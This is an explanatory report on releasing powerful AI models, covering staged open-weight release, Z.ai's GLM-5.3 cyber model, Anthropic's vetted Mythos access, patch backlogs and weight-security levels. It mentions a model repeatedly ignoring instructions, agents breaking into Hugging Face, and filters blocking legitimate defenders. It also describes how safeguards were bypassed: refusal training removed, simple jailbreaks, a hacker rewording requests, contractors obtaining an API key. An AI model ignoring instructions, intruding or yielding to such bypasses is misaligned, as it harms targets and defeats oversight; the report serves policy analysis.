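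Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights could fill some of the gaps that Xu and colleagues found, because it does not depend on developers declaring anything. But covering all of Hugging Face with current methods would require millions of pairwise comparisons. Most methods also work poorly on distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, and assume that each model has one parent, although people often merge several. Cryptographic records could in theory prove how a developer trained a model, including what data it left out, but producing them for a large training run still takes too much computing power.

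These tools help identify a model that someone has already found. Detecting misuse is harder, because developers cannot see how people use downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues cite NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (March 2026) on this difficulty.

Developers can still look for indirect evidence of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, since people probably try the same things with downloaded ones, and checking the modified versions that appear on public platforms. Companies could also share warnings and incident reports. These methods may reveal common misuse but will probably miss a careful group that works offline and publishes nothing.

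### Defences outside the model

Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses or how much they have modified it. In cybersecurity, the most obvious is to patch software faster. A published patch reveals the flaw it fixes, which helps attackers write an exploit. In a hypothetical example, attackers take two days to do this and a hospital takes 30 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 28 days, but would be exposed for only three if it installed the patch in five.

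The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time to prepare. If the best closed model can find a flaw today, an open model may be able to find it in several months, and software owners can use the closed model to look for it first. But somebody then has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it before open models catch up.

In biology, a model can give instructions but cannot supply materials, so suppliers that screen DNA orders can still stop some attackers. Tse and colleagues have mandatory screening in mind. Voluntary screening is weaker because a buyer rejected by one supplier can try another. Screening also doesn't prevent attacks that don't require ordered DNA.

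Tse and colleagues note that to lower the overall risk, such defences have to spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers. A large bank may adopt them in time, but a small clinic may not.

For some harms, there are few safeguards to strengthen. Someone who uses a laptop to make sexual images of a classmate needs no supplier and exploits no flaw that anyone can repair. Social media platforms can limit how far the images spread, but by then the classmate has probably already seen them.

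## Releasing model weights in stages

Defences outside the model help most if they are in place before attackers get the model. A developer can give defenders time to prepare by releasing its model in stages, with checks between them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 by publishing larger and larger versions. In newer plans, the developer usually releases the same model to a small group first and then to larger ones.

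### From private testing to public weights

The table shows five stages for a developer that hopes to publish its weights eventually. The last column lists findings that ought to stop the developer from going further, given the purpose of each stage. It does not describe any company's policy.

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer can check | What should stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
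| Private testing | Employees and hired testers | What the model can do after someone trains its refusals away | A worst-case result above the developer's risk limit |
| Selected partners | Security firms, researchers, owners of important software | What experts can do with the model, and which real flaws it finds | Serious flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
| Hosted access | Customers, then the public | How people try to misuse the model | Dangerous misuse that only filters and bans are holding back |
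| Gated download | Vetted organisations with their own copies | What the model does on other people's machines and after their changes | Modified copies more dangerous than the tests predicted |
| Public weights | Anyone | Modified versions and reports of misuse | Nothing, since this is the last stage |

The developer can reverse the first three stages by closing accounts or shutting down the service. From the fourth stage on, other people hold copies of the weights. Vetting recipients keeps the number of copies small, but one leak makes the model public, as happened to Stable Diffusion in 2022. The developer therefore can't undo the release after the first download, even if the public release comes months later.

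Experience with hosted access can make a model's weights seem safer to release than they are. Suppose a developer bans 500 accounts for attempted hacking in a month, and none of the attempts succeeds. The hosted service has worked well, but this is weak support for publishing the weights, because the same 500 people could then keep trying and the developer could no longer ban them. The developer should ask how far they would have got without the service's filters.

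Hosted fine-tuning falls between hosted access and download. Customers can change the model much more than they could by sending it requests, so they can misuse it in more ways. But the developer can still monitor what they do and end their access.

### Sorting models into tiers

Stages describe how one model moves towards release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers for deciding how open different models should be. A model's openness would depend on a rigorous risk assessment and on how safe its developer has shown it to be.

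Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a comparable one with minimal evaluation. Companies with a safety framework do not always show that they followed it. Meta, for example, released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework. Özcan and colleagues also object to a single rule for all open models. Of the ten text models most downloaded from Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

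More advanced models would face stricter conditions. Centre for Future Generations' *can open weight models ever be safe* adds that developers might eventually make some weights available only to verified users. This would help a university that needs to study a model's internals, but somebody could still pass the file on. It would work best with a few recipients who have good security and would face consequences for sharing the weights.

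Under the proposal, developers should publish model weights only if they have credible evidence that the risks can be managed. This standard is hard to meet because a reassuring test result can prove little. Regulators could keep the strongest models closed indefinitely by applying it strictly, but if they applied it loosely, a developer could pass by reporting a few reassuring results.

### Choosing the most open option the evidence supports

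The American company Thinking Machines Lab published the proposal *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, shortly after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company says it will choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step, then use what it learns to decide on the next step. A model held back today might become safe to publish later, once defences have improved.

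The company wants each kind of access to serve a different purpose. Defenders would get early hosted access to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model and build tools with it. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers would see the model's internals. Researchers learned how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because they could study open weights directly, so a developer that gives nobody access to the weights may miss serious problems. The public would get monitored access, which would show what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are gone.

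Thinking Machines acknowledges a tension in this plan. Defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but each group given access adds people who might misuse it. Going slowly limits that risk, but AI improves so fast that lessons from a long stage may be out of date by the time it ends. The company also has a commercial interest in one of the stages, since it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker.

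Before releasing Inkling, the company ran its own tests and brought in four outside organisations. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and found they were still comparable to existing open models on weapons and cyber tasks.

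The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The decision was reasonable, but it did not test the hardest part of the proposal. Inkling was not at the frontier, and people could already download models as strong or stronger in the dangerous areas. For a model that goes beyond what is already public, the company would have to judge whether society is ready. It has not yet said how it would measure that, what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or what would make it stop, but it plans to publish those details later.

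### What Z.ai announced in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Baptista and Chen covered the announcement for Reuters. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds before. (Concordia AI later wrote its open-weight risk framework with Z.ai.)

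GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and all of its gains came from further training. Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, nevertheless describes the model's cyber ability as emergent and says that it developed "faster than we expected". The surprise was how much better the model also became at exploiting flaws.

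| Test, with scores as Z.ai reported them | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a full exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: the same, in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 roughly matched it at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into working attacks. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, although they also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. On these figures, the model Z.ai was about to publish would help a great deal with finding flaws and was more than twice as good as its predecessor at exploiting them.

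### How the stages worked in practice

Z.ai gave the model to selected security partners first and planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

The company had already tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.ai's Chinese name, reports that these tests uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Axios lists others in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. It describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high in severity, while the other report describes a similar number as medium to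 high.

Z.ai published these totals on a new disclosure site, but neither Axios nor Reuters reported how many of the flaws the software's owners had fixed. The number fixed matters more than the number found, because attackers can't use a flaw on machines that have been updated with the fix. Once the weights come out, attackers can use the same model as the partners to find the flaws that remain.

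Z.ai also planned a programme, Open Source Shield, to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to the model. A separate service, OpenVuln, scans collections of code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai argued that small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed developers should not control those tools. Many of these teams had no access to Mythos, so GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of its kind they could use.

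The two-week delay restricted access less than it sounds. Paying subscribers could already use the main model through Z.ai's service while its weights were unreleased, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which it had been offering anonymously as Ox Alpha. Hosting the main model made sense, because Z.ai could still block customers. Publishing Flash is harder to reconcile with the delay, because published weights cannot be recalled, even for a smaller model.

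By early September, the main weights were on Hugging Face. The model's page there later showed over 410,000 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Downloads are not a count of users, and few people have the equipment to run a model with 753 billion parameters, but there were still far too many copies for anyone to track. Z.ai had acknowledged in August that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

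### What later tests found

On 17 September, CAISI published its own assessment, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai's own figures are consistent with this result. It reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, although different testers ran the two tests.

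Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques worked in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

This comparison is a better measure of Z.ai's two weeks of work than of the total danger. Even excellent refusals would only have delayed a skilled attacker, who can train the model to stop refusing. Better refusals would have mattered more for people with little skill and for those who use the model through a hosting company.

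A French news summary, Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), adds that unrestricted versions were already circulating. It also reports that in Anthropic's tests the Flash version built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40. AI agents wrote the summary from an article in The Decoder and no person checked it before publication, so it is weaker evidence than the reports above. If that figure is accurate, though, the smaller model that Z.ai released early was itself a serious attack tool.

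Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, which customers have more reason to pay for if they believe that open ones are dangerous. Its report therefore deserves scrutiny, especially where it uses test results to judge how much attackers gain. The finding about capability has better support, because testers with different interests agree on it. Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to *Chinese-made open AI GLM-5.3 more than doubles its predecessor's attack-code ability* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

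Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading closed models. It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This matters to defenders too, because a company that lets such a model work on its own network needs to know that it will follow instructions.

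### The dispute over who benefits

Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a commercial interest in the question. Its own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after that break-in is the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. The company used it because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests, according to Axios. A defender with its own copy of a model does not depend on a supplier's filters in an emergency. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help people secure their systems.

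The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026) that most criminal groups are not held up by any single task, such as writing an exploit. They would gain from an assistant that helps with the whole operation, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, and they could run an open model privately. Saxe imagines one criminal managing a team of hacking agents and checking on them only occasionally. If he is right, tests of exploit writing miss much of the help an open model gives criminals, and the risk was already serious before GLM-5.3.

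Nathan Lambert disagreed with the alarm in an October essay, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He saw little public evidence of serious attacks a month after the model became available. That fits his April argument in Interconnects about the cost of running a large model, and it counts against critics' predictions of immediate disaster.

It is weak evidence about the longer run, however. Attackers may need months to build a new tool into their work, and victims may take months more to discover a break-in. Even then, investigators often cannot tell which model the attackers used. Some of the most detailed public accounts of AI-assisted hacking came from Anthropic, which caught people misusing models it hosted. Nobody can write such an account when the model runs on a criminal's own machines.

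In the week of the GLM-5.3 announcement, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The attack came before the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so it is not evidence for or against Z.ai's decision. An open-source agent can also run on a closed model, since the agent is the software that directs the model. Still, the report shows that hackers were already trying to automate attacks with freely available tools.

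A June commentary in Lawfare called the effort to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That would mean putting less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private systems. Most people on either side of the GLM-5.3 dispute would support better security. The commentary's argument for giving up on restrictions is less convincing, because repairing so many systems takes time, and delaying a model's release is one way to gain that time.

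### What two weeks can achieve

Two weeks is enough to run a standard set of tests, train away a model's refusals and test it again, and fix obvious faults in its filters. It also gives partners time to scan their most important code and gives everyone else notice, which is of some use to a security team deciding whether to bring forward an update.

This period is too short for most repairs. Z.ai's 2,436 flaws average about nine per project. The owner has to confirm each one, write a fix that breaks nothing else and distribute it, and users then have to install it. Some owners may have had longer, since the partners were testing before the announcement, but organisations that update their systems once a month would not have finished installing the fixes.

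Z.ai's two-week delay also added little to the time defenders already had. AISI found that open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills. Defenders with access to a strong closed model could use those months, and the delay lengthened them by roughly a tenth. Defenders without such access benefited from the delay only if they were among Z.ai's partners.

The stage was also too short for outsiders to publish their findings before the release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after that model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 34 days after the announcement, when the weights were already public. The reports from Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's institute came out even later. If Z.ai had waited for even one published outside assessment, the stage would have lasted more than twice as long.

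A stage has clearly failed if the weights leak, or if the developer finds a serious problem and publishes anyway. A less obvious failure is a stage in which no result could have stopped the release. Z.ai announced an approximate release date at the start, and neither Reuters nor Axios reported any result that would have made it cancel. Without such a condition, a stage only delays the release, although the developer can do some useful work in that time. The company said it would strengthen the safeguards before release, but Anthropic's results suggest that it did this badly. It also wanted to give defenders a head start, and the best measure of whether it succeeded would be the number of flaws repaired before the weights came out.

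## Giving the strongest models only to vetted users

Z.ai meant to publish GLM-5.3, so its partners could have only a few weeks of early access. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can restrict access to the model's most dangerous abilities for as long as it likes. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named this approach "structured access" in 2022. The developer runs the model on its own computers and controls how people use it, hoping to prevent harmful uses while preserving most of the beneficial ones. Vetted access is a form of structured access in which a user's permissions depend on who they are and what they want to do.

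### From application to approval

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the vetting procedure for security work. Individuals apply for themselves, show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations apply through an administrator and give their legal name, address and registration number.

Applicants then describe their security work and how they will use the model. The higher tiers also require evidence. A penetration testing firm, which clients pay to find weaknesses by attacking their systems, can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference.

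| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

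Approved users get the same models as before with fewer requests blocked. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and approval for security work does not relax the biology filters. The company normally keeps records of participants' activity to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

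These checks vary in strength. Organisations attest to their own security measures, such as replacing access keys every seven days. A criminal with a genuine passport and a plausible story might well get into the lowest tier, which is presumably why Anthropic does not allow exploit development there.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company still had to develop safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating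 system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it started Project Glasswing to help defenders prepare. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

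In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of them are in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

### More flaws than people could fix

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total, and said it could not yet describe their findings in full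 without putting users at risk.

It did publish detailed counts from a separate scan that used Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers only flaws of high or critical severity.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported and rated them | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| The checks confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The checks also confirmed the severity | 1,094 |
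| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers fixed them | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to see before anyone checked them. Across all severity levels, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculates a repair rate below 1% by dividing these 97 fixes by the partners' 10,000 flaws, but the two figures describe different sets of software.

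Anthropic pointed out that maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for repairs, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck, since a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked the company to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the shortage of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the rest.

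Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's published records about five months into the project. The analysis was for VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about software flaws. By then, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. Its dashboard showed 421 fixed, while its more detailed ledger listed only 202. On either count, maintainers had fixed less than 2%.

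The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings from the ledger, more than had been fixed.

### What a head start is worth

The case for restricting a model like Mythos Preview is that defenders can repair flaws before attackers get something as good. A simple sum estimates how much that achieves:

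**flaws still open = real flaws found − (fixes per month × months of head start)**

If 90% of the 26,153 findings are real, roughly the share among the serious ones that people had checked by May, there are about 23,500 flaws. The number of fixes on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 97 in late May to 421 around the start of September, or roughly 100 a month. The table uses head starts of six and 12 months. Six months is within the 4 to 7 months AISI measured between closed and open models, and 12 months is the longest Anthropic expected many other companies to take to catch up.

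| Fixes per month | Still open after 6 months | Still open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (roughly the recorded rate) | 22,900 | 22,300 |
| 1,000 (assumed) | 17,500 | 11,500 |
| 3,900 (assumed) | 100 | 0 |

Holding a model back achieves little unless somebody also pays for the repairs. At the recorded rate of 100 fixes a month, an extra six months of secrecy allows time to fix only 600 more flaws, compared with 6,000 at 1,000 fixes a month.

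The actual head start was about five months. By early September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

The sum is too optimistic because it leaves out any flaws found later. Between May and the start of September, Anthropic's total rose by about 3,100 while maintainers fixed about 320, so the backlog grew.

In other respects the calculation is too pessimistic. Maintainers can repair the worst flaws first, and an attacker with an equally good model still has to find the ones that remain. The calculation also omits the partners' own software, where the head start probably did the most good, because companies can repair their own code much faster than volunteers can deal with reports from outside. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used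 Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so some of the most useful defensive work did not depend on the restricted model.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide access now

OpenAI had started its own programme two months before Glasswing, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot for defenders alongside stronger safeguards for everyone else. OpenAI mostly relaxed the restrictions on models the public could already use, whereas Anthropic had withheld a whole model. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers, with a more permissive model called GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations. Individuals can verify their identity online and companies can apply through an OpenAI representative, according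 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed in May, in which a user asks for an exploit for a publicly known flaw in web software. Standard GPT-5.5 declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit and a test server to try it on, but refuses to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI previewed with defenders of critical infrastructure, will also run it against a live website. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

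Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement in June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, but the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests that touched on certain dangerous topics. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. The current pair, released in November, also share one underlying model. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme in either field. Glasswing's members are moving to the Specialized Access tier.

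This division lets the public use a frontier model for ordinary work, which the original Glasswing did not. But it relies more on the filters, since anyone who bypasses Fable's safeguards gains access to the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. In June, a reported bypass led to a US export directive, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models. It later had two outside organisations test the filters on Fable 5.1, the next version, and reported no evidence of a critical bypass.

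### Vetted access in biology

Anthropic runs its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes a first group of participants who could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic sent everyone else's questions about life sciences research to one of its less capable Opus models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before approving them. It also acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards hinder some beneficial research.

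The head-start argument is weaker in biology. Developers can fix a software flaw and send the fix to millions of machines, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. Researchers could use the head start to develop vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders, but this would take much longer than fixing software. Vetted access mainly lets useful research continue under restrictions that may have to last for years.

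### Companies choose whom to protect

Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A private company decided which banks got access, and a bank that had it could find its own security flaws sooner than a rival that didn't.

Anthropic defends its choice of partners by saying that many other people depend on their software. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work. Until one exists, Anthropic makes the decisions, and an organisation it rejects can reapply after seven days. The US government also has a role in reviewing the highest tier, but a foreign applicant would not regard its opinion as neutral.

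The Stimson Center, a think tank, argues in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that restricted access reduces competition and transparency, and lets a few companies and US agencies decide who may use powerful AI and which questions it will answer. It also worries that a less well-meaning company could later use the same justification to restrict access, that governments could use safety rules to punish companies that displease them, and that money spent on restricting models will not go into repairing vulnerable systems.

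Users of a hosted model depend on the company to tell them when it switches them to a different model, and the launch of Fable 5 gave critics an example. When Anthropic's filters suspected a user of distilling Fable into another model, they passed the request to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers protested, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

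The Stimson Center's objection is weakest in the case of Mythos, where it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right. Publishing the model in April would have given it to attackers too, when maintainers had repaired very few flaws. The restriction also gave Anthropic only a brief advantage, since open models caught up with Mythos Preview within months. A permanent system of gatekeepers would be much harder to justify. The repair figures also support the Stimson Center's complaint about priorities, and Anthropic itself now describes verifying and patching flaws as the bottleneck.

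### Small organisations and poorer countries

Glasswing began with some of the world's largest companies. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access abroad. The Stimson Center warns that countries which rely on American models could lose access whenever the US government chooses. It expects many to prefer open models, which are often cheaper and which they can adapt to local needs.

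Anthropic has mainly responded by offering the model's results without access to the model. In August it began running Claude Security's scans on Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that security companies were building the model into products that defenders already use. It also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Individual researchers, including volunteers who maintain open-source projects, can apply for Defense Access.

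Some of the benefit reaches people outside these programmes. If a partner repairs a flaw in Linux, a clinic that runs Linux in a poor country is safer once it installs the update. But if a local firm wrote the clinic's patient-records system, the clinic gets no such help with it unless that firm can obtain a good model and has somebody who knows how to use it. Claude Security's Mythos scans, for example, were available only to customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans.

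### Blocked defenders and disguised attackers

Filters also stop people with good reasons for asking. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters cautious. On average they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes over harmless requests. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60% less often for programmers using Claude Code, partly because it now let everyone use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Even approved participants have some requests refused by mistake.

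Vetting helps defenders only if they apply before they need access, because even a two-day review is too slow during an attack. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company turned to an open model because filters had blocked its requests.

Filters also miss many attackers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a fairly unskilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, and whose working files were obtained by investigators at OALABS Research. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 nine. The hacker presented the work as an authorised security test and, if a model objected, reworded the request less aggressively.

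Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. That is a good argument for vetting users while the strongest models remain closed. Anthropic requires in-house teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Applicants can lie about approval as well as intent, but they have to do it under a verified name, and Anthropic can check their records later.

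### When outsiders get in

Vetting reportedly failed on the day Glasswing began, when a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) based its account on documents and an unnamed source. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was hosted from details that hackers had earlier taken from the AI training company Mercor. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

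David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was not surprised, since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then over 99%, compared with about 2.5% for a team of 25, the limit in Anthropic's highest tier. Giving more people access in response to the complaint about exclusion therefore makes a leak more likely.

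The reports contain no evidence that China already has the model, although Lindner also inferred that it must. A leaked login is much less serious than leaked weights because the developer can cancel it, but only after noticing the intruder. In this case, the group reportedly used the model for two weeks before journalists wrote about it.

Anthropic now requires customer organisations in the two higher tiers to use company-controlled devices and run background checks on their staff. The April group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so stricter vetting of customers would not have kept it out.

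## Protecting models that are kept closed

The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model but had no copy of it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later account of what appears to be the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of their access. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, rivals can copy some of its abilities by training on its answers, and the model can do harm even while only its developer has it.

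### Five levels of security for weights

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model of that kind costs less than a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting outdated software to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

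The researchers interviewed over 30 experts about which attackers could use each method. They then defined five security levels, each including the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
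| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a network with no outside connection, except when serving users |

Limiting how fast data can leave a network works because model files are large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about half an hour at one gigabyte per second. At one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, and some thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate use.

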